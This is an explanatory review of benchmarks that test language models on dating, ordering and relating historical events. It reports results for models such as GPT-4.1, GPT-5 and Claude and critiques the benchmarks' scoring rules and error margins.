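GPT-4.1 had given the right year for every event, so it could have sorted any list perfectly by writing out the years. Results from a second set of events, most of them at least 50 years apart, also suggest that it didn't rely on exact years. Wider gaps should help a model that relies on a rough sense of period but make no difference to one that uses exact years. With the wider gaps, the share of perfect lists rose from 45% to 55% for five events and from 10% to 20% for ten. However, there were only 20 lists of each length, so each rise amounts to two more perfect lists and could easily be chance.

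### What reasoning changes

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also had models sort US presidents. They left out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump, who served non-consecutive terms, which left 43 names. GPT-4.1 sorted 36% of the ten-name lists perfectly and none of the lists with 30 or more names.

Its results on the full list show a weakness of this material, which is that a model can order the presidents by reciting a memorised list, without using dates. GPT-4.1 apparently did this. It put the 43 names in almost perfect order, with a tau of 1.000, but none of its lists matched exactly because it nearly always added names. The added names were always those of presidents, and the only presidents missing from the original list were Cleveland and Trump. Recitation would also explain why the model did better on all 43 presidents than on a random 20.

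Models that reasoned before answering did far better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which lets it write out its reasoning first, sorted every list perfectly at all ten lengths. Without that setting, it failed on long lists much as GPT-4.1 did. GPT-5 was perfect at medium and high reasoning effort, made a mistake at only one list length at low effort, and failed on long lists at minimal effort. These detailed results don't support the paper's abstract, which groups low effort with the weak settings.

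The comparison between the two versions of Claude is the best evidence that earlier failures came from not using the dates. In one published example of its reasoning, Claude wrote down the presidents' terms of office, removed the presidents who weren't on the list and gave the order. But the order of the presidents appears in many books and websites, so a model that orders them perfectly may still make mistakes on 100 assorted events.

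In a harder version, the model had to choose the presidents who met a condition and then sort them. The table shows how often it chose exactly the right names in 100 attempts.

| Model (2025) | First name starts with A, B or C (8 names) | Born in Ohio or Virginia (15 names) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 100 | 100 |

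GPT-4.1 often applied the letters to surnames and added presidents such as Biden and Bush. On the question about birthplaces, it wrongly included James Buchanan and Millard Fillmore every time. These failures are weak evidence about how well the model reasons about time. The knowledge check covered the year each presidency began, not where the president was born, so GPT-4.1 may have had the birthplaces wrong.

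When the reasoning models had the right names, they sorted them easily. Claude with extended thinking produced more perfect lists for Ohio and Virginia when it chose the names itself (97) than when it was given the correct names (82). Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman suggest that choosing the names made the model check them more carefully.

### Placing events in periods

The same study tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell when dates made something impossible. In one set of questions, it had to judge whether a president could have used a particular invention while in office. GPT-4.1 was right at least 90% of the time in every batch, and usually more than 95%.

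At least one of the mistakes the paper lists for GPT-4.1 was a correct answer. The model lost credit for saying that Ulysses S. Grant could not have used the White House telephone as president, which the answer key marks as possible. According to the paper itself, the White House had no telephone until 1879, two years after Grant left office.

Another set of questions asked GPT-4.1 whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. In batches of six questions, half with the answer yes, accuracy fell from 95.0% for two presidents to 91.0% for three and 85.4% for four. In most of the additional errors, GPT-4.1 said that the presidents' lives did not overlap when they did.

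A program needs only the latest birth and the earliest death to apply the rule given earlier, however many people the question names. But a model has to recall two more dates for each extra person, and the study's knowledge check didn't cover births and deaths. Some of the decline may therefore come from models not knowing the dates.

### From two events to eight

In TIME, which Wei and colleagues published in May 2025, the model receives a text and has to find the dates in it. The set has 38,522 questions of 11 types in three parts:

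- **Wikidata**: stories that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from dated facts about linked people and organisations.
- **News**: topics with an average of 871 articles each, from which a search program picks the three that best match the question.
- **Dialogue**: 45 long conversations held over many sessions, with many relative dates such as "last Saturday".

In one type of question, the model compares two events, and in another it puts a list of events in order. The scores below are percentages from the smaller, hand-checked version of the question set. A sorting answer counts as correct only if the whole list is right.

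| Part | Events to sort | Model | Comparing two | Sorting all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | 8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 93.33 | 33.33 |
| Wikidata | 8 | o3-mini | 93.33 | 33.33 |
| Wikidata | 8 | GPT-4o | 90.00 | 20.00 |
| News | 3 | o3-mini | 63.33 | 27.59 |
| News | 3 | GPT-4o | 46.67 | 13.79 |
| Dialogue | 8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.67 | 10.00 |
| Dialogue | 8 | o3-mini | 86.67 | 10.00 |
| Dialogue | 8 | GPT-4o | 76.67 | 0.00 |

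Wei and colleagues take the low sorting scores as a sign that models struggle to build a timeline. For DeepSeek-R1 on the Wikidata part, much of the gap between its scores on pairs and on full lists arises because a list is correct only if every neighbouring pair is in order. Eight events have seven neighbouring pairs, so a model that ordered each pair correctly 93.33% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get 62% of the lists right (0.9333⁷ ≈ 0.62). Neighbouring events are also closer in time than two events picked at random, and so harder to order. An accuracy of 85.5% on neighbouring pairs would reduce the share of perfect lists to 33%.

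The scores are also imprecise. The Wikidata part of the smaller set has 322 questions over 11 types, or about 30 of each. A score of 33.33 is probably 10 right answers out of 30, so the true rate could be from about 19% to 51%. But the full set shows the same contrast, with the reasoning model QwQ-32B scoring 93.53 on comparing two events and 25.38 on sorting about 1,300 lists.

The news lists have only three events, so random guessing would get one list in six right, or 17%. GPT-4o did no better than chance, and o3-mini did only slightly better. With eight events, guessing would succeed once in 40,320 attempts, so a score of 28% on the news lists is far less impressive than 33% on the Wikidata lists. The search program may also have lowered the news scores, since three articles out of hundreds may not mention all three events.

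### Ten languages

In *HistoryBankQA*, Mandal, Khandelwal and Gupta (2025) tested how well language models date and order events in ten languages. They had GPT-4o extract more than 10 million dated events from the summary boxes of Wikipedia articles, then built six types of question from them, covering dates, durations, relations between periods, order, counts, and earlier editions of recurring events such as elections. GPT-4o and four small models answered up to 10,000 questions of each type in each language, with no supporting text.

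GPT-4o scored higher overall than all four small models, the best of which was Gemma 2. The table shows GPT-4o's scores in percent. In the three ordering tests, it had to arrange events, pick the right order from several options, and say whether a given order was right.

| Language | Exact date | Arrange | Pick | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 48.8 | 40.3 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Bengali | 48.9 | 40.1 | 65.0 | 51.1 |
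| German | 43.3 | 36.7 | 61.4 | 57.7 |
| French | 47.2 | 37.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 |
| Indonesian | 60.3 | 44.4 | 67.6 | 53.2 |
| Hindi | 52.5 | 43.6 | 66.8 | 52.7 |
| Italian | 36.6 | 40.7 | 68.8 | 57.6 |
| Portuguese | 65.9 | 56.7 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Russian | 58.1 | 52.3 | 76.4 | 62.9 |
| Spanish | 58.9 | 44.9 | 67.1 | 54.7 |

Each language has its own events, taken from its own Wikipedia. The English set draws on 8.2 million events and the Portuguese set on about 10,000. GPT-4o may score higher in Portuguese than in English because the Portuguese events are better known, so the scores don't show that it understands time better in Portuguese. A fair comparison would use the same questions, translated into every language.

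Other results suggest that the questions or the scoring differ between languages. On durations, GPT-4o scored 31.8% in English and between 79% and 91% in every other language. One model wrote the English questions about dates and durations, and another wrote the rest, which may explain the difference. When asked which of two periods contained the other, GPT-4o scored 70.7% in English but 8.3% in Bengali. Guessing would give about 50%, so the scoring probably rejected correct Bengali answers that didn't match the expected wording.

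The true-or-false scores are low for a different reason. GPT-4o probably didn't check each English order by sorting the events itself. If it had, with the 40.3% success rate it had when arranging them, it would have been right about 64% of the time, since each list had three events and half of the given orders were correct. It was right only 55.6% of the time. As with the one-word answers in the robustness study, a format that encourages a quick answer seems to draw out less of the model's knowledge.

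### Asking for the same fact in another way

A model that knows a dated fact should be able to use it however the question is worded. Wallat and colleagues tested this by automatically changing questions. Most of the questions came from a set based on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, but those for the reversal test came from Wikidata.

| Change | Example | Effect across the six models |
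|---|---|---|
| Relative date | "in 2019" becomes "5 years ago" | Lost 28% to 50% of the right answers |
| Reversal | "Who was president in 2005?" becomes "When was Bush president?" | Lost 47% to 68% of the right answers |
| Year moved to the front | "In 2019, who…" | Raised the total of right answers by 1% to 5% |

A model gave contradictory answers about the footballer Bernardo Corradi. Its answer was Fiorentina when the question was which team he played for in 2006, but Inter Milan when the question used "17 years ago" instead. When asked when he had played for Fiorentina, its answer was that he never had.

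Relative dates caused errors even though all the models could work out which year was five years ago. Llama lost 50% of its right answers when the question gave a relative date and 48% when it gave no date, so the relative date did not measurably help it.

Wallat and colleagues interpret the reversal results as evidence that many right answers don't rest on a sound understanding of the fact. That interpretation is too strong, because answering the reversed question requires more knowledge. Someone can know that Bush was president in 2005 without knowing the years in which his presidency began and ended. The scoring is also a problem, because the reversed questions all have dates as answers, and the automatic judge used to score them was unreliable in the dating test when models wrote dates in different ways.

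The sizes of the three effects aren't comparable either. For relative dates and reversals, the researchers counted how many right answers became wrong and ignored wrong answers that became right. For the position of the year, they compared totals, so changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Each model also answered each question only once. Asking each question twice with the same wording would show how many answers change by chance, and only losses beyond that level could be attributed to the wording.

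Changes in the answers can still warn of errors when there is no answer key. Wallat and colleagues measured how well Llama's answers to 3,000 questions agreed with its answers to the altered versions. They used this agreement alone to predict whether each original answer was right, and did a modest 14.9% better than a baseline that always made the same prediction.

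## Scoring the answer, the dates behind it and its consistency

A correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows the dates behind it. Suppose a model answers "Who was mayor when Velden Bridge opened?" with "Karl Moen, who was mayor from 2005 to 2011". The name is right, but Moen's term ran from 2004 to 2010. A model with these dates would still name Moen correctly for six of the seven calendar years he was in office, so a test that scores only names would usually miss the error.

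Two question sets are designed to catch such mistakes. In TDBench, Kim and colleagues score the dates a model gives as well as its answers. In TNR, Qian and colleagues follow each question with a claim about the same facts for the model to judge. On TDBench's questions about current facts from Wikipedia, eight models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date only 35.2% of the time.

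### Scoring the dates

TDBench has three scores:

- **Answer accuracy**: the share of responses with the right answer.
- **Time accuracy**: the share of responses with the right dates. If the question requires two dates and only one is right, the response gets half credit.
- **Joint accuracy**: the share of responses in which the answer and every required date are right, with no partial credit.

The dates a response must give depend on the question's time condition. "Which mayor took office after 2003?" requires only a start date, while "Which mayor took office before 2001 and left after 2003?" requires both a start date and an end date. A question about the present requires only a start date, because the fact has no end date yet. The prompt asks for the dates, and a response that omits them counts as wrong on the dates.

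The table gives the results for current facts, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Answer right | Answer and date right | Right answers with a wrong or missing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.9 | 48.8 | 34 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 69.3 | 32.8 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 64.6 | 56.7 | 12 |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 62.7 | 34.1 | 46 |
| Granite 3.1 (8B) | 49.6 | 26.1 | 47 |
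| GPT-3.5 | 47.5 | 22.4 | 53 |
| GPT-4 | 44.5 | 29.6 | 33 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 42.9 | 30.9 | 28 |
| Average | 56.9 | 35.2 | 38 |

Requiring the right date as well as the right answer lowers the score by 21.7 points on average, so about 38% of the right answers came with a wrong or missing date. It also changes the ranking, since GPT-4o gave the most right answers but Llama gave the most with the right date.

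The gap was larger when a question had only two possible answers. On questions about same-sex marriage and adoption law, such as whether joint adoption is legal in Argentina, the models averaged 83.5% when only the answer was scored and 40.7% when the dates also had to be correct. Granite had the highest answer accuracy, 90.1%, but its joint accuracy was 28.6%. A model can get such a question right by guessing, so checking the date is especially useful.

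Some of the gap that Kim and colleagues describe as hallucination probably has a simpler cause. In an open-book test with the dates in the prompt, the models averaged 58.0% on questions with one answer and 40.6% when the dates also had to be right. The models didn't need to remember anything, so they may have left dates out or copied the wrong ones.

### How far to trust the judge

Models write dates in many ways, so Kim and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-R1-14B, to compare them with the correct ones. They checked 130 of its verdicts by hand and found 91.1% correct, though with so small a sample the true figure could be from about 85% to 95%. Some errors came from checking an end date when the question required only a start date, and others from failing to match "April 1993" with 28 April 1993. GPT-4o reached 95.5% as a judge, but they did not use it for the main results because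 it was also one of the eight models under test.

If the judge erred only by rejecting correct dates, and erred as often on right answers as on others, its mistakes would explain about 5 of the 21.7 points. Most of the gap is therefore real, though its exact size is uncertain.

The researchers also compared TDBench's overall verdicts with human ones, using 125 responses for each type of task. The F1 score was 0.97 for current facts, 0.91 for multi-step questions and 0.88 for questions about Allen relations, so the results for Allen relations are the least reliable.

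The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, but its results are for older models. In their conference slides, *TDBench*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) still report the 21.7-point gap for eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

### Where the models failed

The models did best on conditions Kim and colleagues label "equal" and worst on "contains" and "overlaps". They also did better on conditions about the start of a period than on conditions about its end. These labels don't isolate the difficulty of each relation, because the questions differ in other ways. A "started by" question gives one date to match, as in "a president who starts in September 2000", while a "meets" question, such as who left office "exactly half a year before" a given date, mainly tests subtraction.

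Accuracy also depended on how many right answers a question had. In the open-book test, average answer accuracy was 58.0% for questions with one answer, 44.8% for those with several and 33.9% for those with none. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only slightly, from 67.8% on questions with one answer to 62.4% on those with none, but Mixtral's fell from 49.9% to 7.8%. One question with no right answer asked which US president had left office exactly half a year before 20 January 2001. A model answered Bill Clinton, who left office on 20 January 2001 itself. It probably made this error because the date in the question matched one in the supplied facts.

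When the models had to answer from memory, accuracy on questions about countries' leaders rose gradually for periods from 1985 to 2010, with a jump in 1990–1995. Across leaders, athletes and organisations, accuracy peaked in 2010–2015 and fell in 2020–2025. The models had probably been trained on less text about the most recent years.

TDBench's three-step questions show that a model can reach the right answer despite an earlier mistake. The question about the 24th Summer Olympics requires the model to identify the Games, then the host country and date, and finally the president. GPT-4o named the right person 90.4% of the time, but it got the host or date wrong in 26.3% of the cases where it had identified the Games correctly. At least 26.3% of all its responses therefore contained an error in the first two steps, while only 9.6% ended with a wrong name. This means at least 16.7% reached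 the right name despite an error, though the error may sometimes have been as small as a wrong month.

Granite usually failed later, naming the wrong person 77.8% of the time after identifying the host and date correctly. Examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy on multi-step questions from 67.2% to 92.4%, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 63.1% to 39.4%.

### Answering a question and judging a claim

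In TNR, the model sees the question and its claim in separate prompts. A pair about Velden could be the question "How many mayors took office between 2000 and 2012?" and the claim "Three mayors took office between 2000 and 2012". The right responses are "two" and "false".

Qian and colleagues define the consistency rate as the share of pairs for which the model gets both parts right, and regard it as a measure of how robust the model's reasoning is. The table compares it with the product of the two separate scores, which is what the rate would be if success on the two parts were independent.

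| | Question right | Claim right | Product | Consistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.11 | 98.33 | 94.5 | 95.00 |
| GPT-5 | 89.66 | 94.87 | 85.1 | 85.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83.60 | 92.62 | 77.4 | 77.76 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 81.01 | 85.87 | 69.6 | 70.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.97 | 77.45 | 53.4 | 54.82 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 47.37 | 55.66 | 26.4 | 27.90 |

GPT-5 judged the claim correctly almost as often when it had answered the question wrongly (93.3%) as when it had answered it correctly (95.0%). It got both parts wrong for about 65 of the 9,398 pairs, compared with 50 expected by chance.

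The consistency rate therefore adds very little to what the two separate scores show about GPT-5. If its wrong answers came mainly from misunderstanding the facts, it should have failed on both parts together much more often. Its mistakes seem instead to be specific to one task, or slips that it might not repeat. Asking it the same question twice would help to distinguish these two cases.

Judging a claim can also be easier than answering the question behind it. A model that counts four mayors when there were two would still correctly reject the claim that there were three.

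### GPT-5's errors

Qian and colleagues class a pair as simple if it needs one reasoning step, medium if it needs two or three, and hard if it needs at least four. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Pairs | GPT-5, question | GPT-5, claim | GPT-5, both | People, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, dates and order | 94.74 | 98.99 | 93.73 | 100.00 |
| Simple, counts and averages | 89.31 | 87.56 | 78.61 | 100.00 |
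| Medium, dates and order | 93.65 | 97.51 | 91.16 | 96.67 |
| Medium, counts and averages | 94.10 | 95.75 | 90.29 | 93.33 |
| Hard, dates and order | 84.50 | 91.08 | 77.18 | 86.67 |
| Hard, counts and averages | 81.40 | 97.93 | 79.76 | 93.33 |

GPT-5 did much worse on simple counts and averages than on medium ones, so the number of steps doesn't fully determine how hard a pair is for it. People had no such difficulty, so the wording or scoring of the simple numerical pairs may be at fault.

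Of the 972 GPT-5 answers marked wrong, 47.9% were incorrect, 10.4% were incomplete, and 6.2% were refusals or false claims that no answer exists. Another 35.3% contained a valid answer with unwanted detail, such as the date of each event when the question asked only how many there were. Counting these last answers as correct would raise GPT-5's score on the questions from 89.7% to about 93.3%.

GPT-5 sometimes got only one part of a pair right because it took a shortcut. For example, it correctly calculated the date 327 days after 2 September 2008, but when judging the claim it estimated the date and was off by a month. When it got both parts wrong, the causes included missed events and confusion between Allen's "finishes" and "finished by" relations.

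Another published error is a rounding problem. GPT-5 calculated a monthly average of about 0.46 and answered 0.50, which counted as right. It then rejected the claim that the average was 0.5, because 0.46 is slightly less, and this counted as wrong. The scoring program rounds answers to one decimal place, but the claim doesn't mention rounding.

The human scores come from only 60 questions, ten for each row of the table, with three people answering each question. If the three people's results on a question were unrelated, the 95% range for their consistency rate would be about 91% to 97%. If they always succeeded or failed together, it would be about 86% to 98%. GPT-5's 85.2% is below both ranges, so people were probably more consistent overall. Ten questions are too few for a reliable comparison within a single row.

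### Right answers with invalid steps

Examining the reasoning itself is a more direct check. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* with TRACE, the generator of Allen-relation puzzles with a preset difficulty. The model has to write each step as a relation between two events and then answer yes or no. A program works out which relations the given facts allow for each pair of events and compares them with the model's steps.

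Most of the drop in Claude Sonnet 4.6's performance comes from this check. At the highest of six difficulty levels, with 16 events, 75.5% of its responses reached the right answer using only valid steps. Another 22.0% reached it with at least one invalid step, so 97.5% of its final answers were right. The same figures for GPT-5-mini were 72.5% and 15.0%, for a total of 87.5%. Averaged over all levels, the share of responses with a right answer but invalid steps was 7.8% for DeepSeek-R1, 12.2% for GPT-5-mini and 13.9% for Claude, compared with up to 28% for the mid-sized models.

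Zhou and colleagues call these responses "spurious guessing", which is too harsh for some of them. A step counts as valid only if it gives exactly the relations that all the facts together allow. If the facts imply that the flood came before the meeting, the intermediate step "before or meets" is true but not specific enough, and the program rejects it. Long solutions also contain more steps, and a single rejected step makes the reasoning count as invalid.

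The researchers limited each response to 8,192 tokens (pieces of words), and DeepSeek-R1 reached that limit before finishing 74 of the 200 questions at the hardest level. These failures were not errors of logic, so a table of results should list unfinished responses separately from wrong ones.

### The hardest relations and combinations

In *ChronoSense*, Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) tested Allen's relations more evenly than TDBench does, with 500 test questions for each relation. They gave models the start and end years of two events and asked whether a stated relation between them was true or false. The table shows GPT-4o's percentage accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

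| Relation | Accuracy | Reverse relation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | 91.4 | after | 95.6 |
| meets | 91.0 | met by | 86.4 |
| overlaps | 88.4 | overlapped by | 84.2 |
| starts | 84.6 | started by | 89.6 |
| during | 87.8 | contains | 88.4 |
| finishes | 90.8 | finished by | 92.6 |
| equals | 69.0 | | |

On average across seven models, "before" and "after" were the easiest relations in nearly every setting. The hardest was "equals" or "finishes", depending on the prompt, and both require checking whether two endpoints are the same. TDBench, by contrast, found "equal" conditions easiest, perhaps because a model can often answer by finding the question's dates in the supplied facts.

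GPT-4o had little trouble with "overlaps" here, but the models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested on stories almost never recognised it. Although the models and scores differ, the contrast suggests that the hard part in stories is finding when events end, rather than comparing known dates.

Some of the lowest ChronoSense scores have little to do with temporal reasoning. Gemma 2 scored 9% without examples, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it often failed to answer "True" or "False". GPT-4o fell from 87% to 65% when the prompt told it to think step by step. The researchers cut off responses at 512 tokens in that test, which they acknowledge may have removed some correct answers.

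*ETRQA* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers questions that combine a time range with a comparison, such as which team LeBron James played for longest between 2009 and 2015. It has about 160,000 questions from Wikidata, with names replaced by codes and the dated facts supplied in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.3 (70B) when given worked examples.

| Time range in the question | No comparison | Order, such as "first" | Duration, such as "longest" |
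|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 88.9 | 67.0 |
| Explicit: "from 2009 to 2015" | 82.9 | 84.2 | 67.9 |
| Implicit: "while James played for the Heat" | 82.3 | 82.0 | 63.8 |
| Relative: "during the 2 years before 2002" | 75.6 | 73.6 | 58.3 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that combined questions are harder, but for this model the difficulty comes from comparing durations. Adding a duration comparison to a time range lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points, while adding an order comparison changed it by no more than two points.

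Without worked examples, the same model also did badly when the answer was a length of time, getting 56.5% correct compared with 87.2% for a single date. Its accuracy was 82.7% on facts dated to the year and about 75% on those dated to the month or day. A length of time can also be ambiguous. Moen's term from 2004 to 2010 lasted six years by subtraction but included parts of seven calendar years, so the question has to make clear which count is expected.

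### Lists of answers with dates

If a question asks for every post a person has held, with dates, an answer can be partly right in several ways. Dumitru, Venktesh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating List Construction and Temporal Understanding capabilities of Large Language Models*, built the TLQA set from such questions about politicians and athletes. They score the names with precision and recall, and compare the dates as sets of years:

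- temporal overlap = years in both answers ÷ years in the gold answer
- temporal Jaccard = years in both answers ÷ years in either answer

If a model dates Moen's term as mayor to 2005–2012 and the gold answer is 2004–2010, the two ranges share six years. The overlap is 6 of the 7 years in the gold answer, or 0.86, and the Jaccard score is 6 of the 9 years covered by either range, or 0.67. A model could get a perfect overlap by dating every post from 1900 to 2026, but its Jaccard score would be very low.

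The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini with a few examples in the prompt. In the open-book test, the model received the fact box from the person's Wikipedia article.

| Test | Precision | Recall | Temporal overlap | Temporal Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.625 | 0.451 | 0.595 | 0.533 |
| Open-book | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.937 |

When answering from memory, the model left out more than half of the posts and teams. Dumitru and colleagues calculate date scores only for names that match the gold list, so a model that lists just the one post it knows well can still get high date scores. Recall is therefore needed to interpret them.

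One answer published as an error is arguably correct. The question was which teams David Beckham played for between 2000 and 2010, and the key lists LA Galaxy as 2007–2010. The model lost credit for answering 2007–2012, although Beckham stayed at the club until 2012. It is unclear from the question whether the dates should cover his whole time at a club or only the part within the range.

### Scoring rules

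Many of these disputed results come from rules that the test makers left open. They should set the rules before testing any model, and the prompt should include any rules that affect how the model should answer.

| Case | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary years | If the graph can't show who held the post at the time in question, accept either holder or both. | "Who was mayor in 2004?" Accept Roth, Moen or both names. |
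| Partial dates | Accept a date that matches the gold date in the unit the question asks for. | For a question about the month, "April 1993" matches 28 April 1993, but "1993" is incomplete. |
| Aliases | Accept other names recorded for the same entity, but not similar names of different ones. | "Real Madrid" matches "Real Madrid CF", but "England under-21" does not match "England". |
| Rounding | State the number of decimal places, and use the same rule for questions and claims. | If the claim says "0.5 to one decimal place", a calculated 0.46 makes it true. |
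| No such person | Accept "no one" if the supplied facts rule out every candidate, and count "I don't know" separately. | "According to these facts, who chaired the Harbour Board in 2009?" The answer is "no one". |

### Counting independent sources

One misunderstanding of a graph or passage can make many answers wrong. In the Velden example, misdating the flood made six of twelve answers wrong. The usual formula for a margin of error therefore doesn't fit questions from the same graph or passage, because it requires each question to be a separate piece of evidence.

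If each source supplies *m* questions, and *ρ* is the correlation between a model's results on two questions from the same source, the margin of error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

TRACE has 200 questions at each difficulty level, five from each of 40 graphs. Claude's score of 75.5% at the hardest level has a margin of about ±6 points if all the answers are independent. If answers to questions on the same graph have a correlation of 0.3, the margin is about ±9 points, and with a correlation of 1 it is about ±13. Claude's three-point lead over GPT-5-mini could easily be chance.

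The effect can be much larger when each source supplies more questions. Sakhawat and colleagues scored 101,880 pairs of events. If the pairs were independent, DeepSeek's accuracy of 45.2% would have a margin of only ±0.3 points. But the pairs come from 360 passages, and 360 independent results would have a margin of about ±5 points. TDBench's 6,177 Wikipedia questions probably come from about 2,059 queries, because its generator words each query in three ways.

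Test makers can reduce the problem by taking fewer similar questions from each source, as Luo and colleagues do by using each template only once per set of facts. They can also calculate the margin with a bootstrap that draws whole sources at random instead of single questions:

1. Draw as many graphs or passages as the test contains, allowing repeats.
2. Include every question from each one drawn, and recalculate the score.
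3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Use the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two models, the program should use the same draws for both and calculate the difference between their scores on each draw, since a hard passage tends to lower both scores. If all the questions come from one large graph, as TNR's do, there is only one source to draw, so the test makers can instead draw groups of questions that share a person, office or event.
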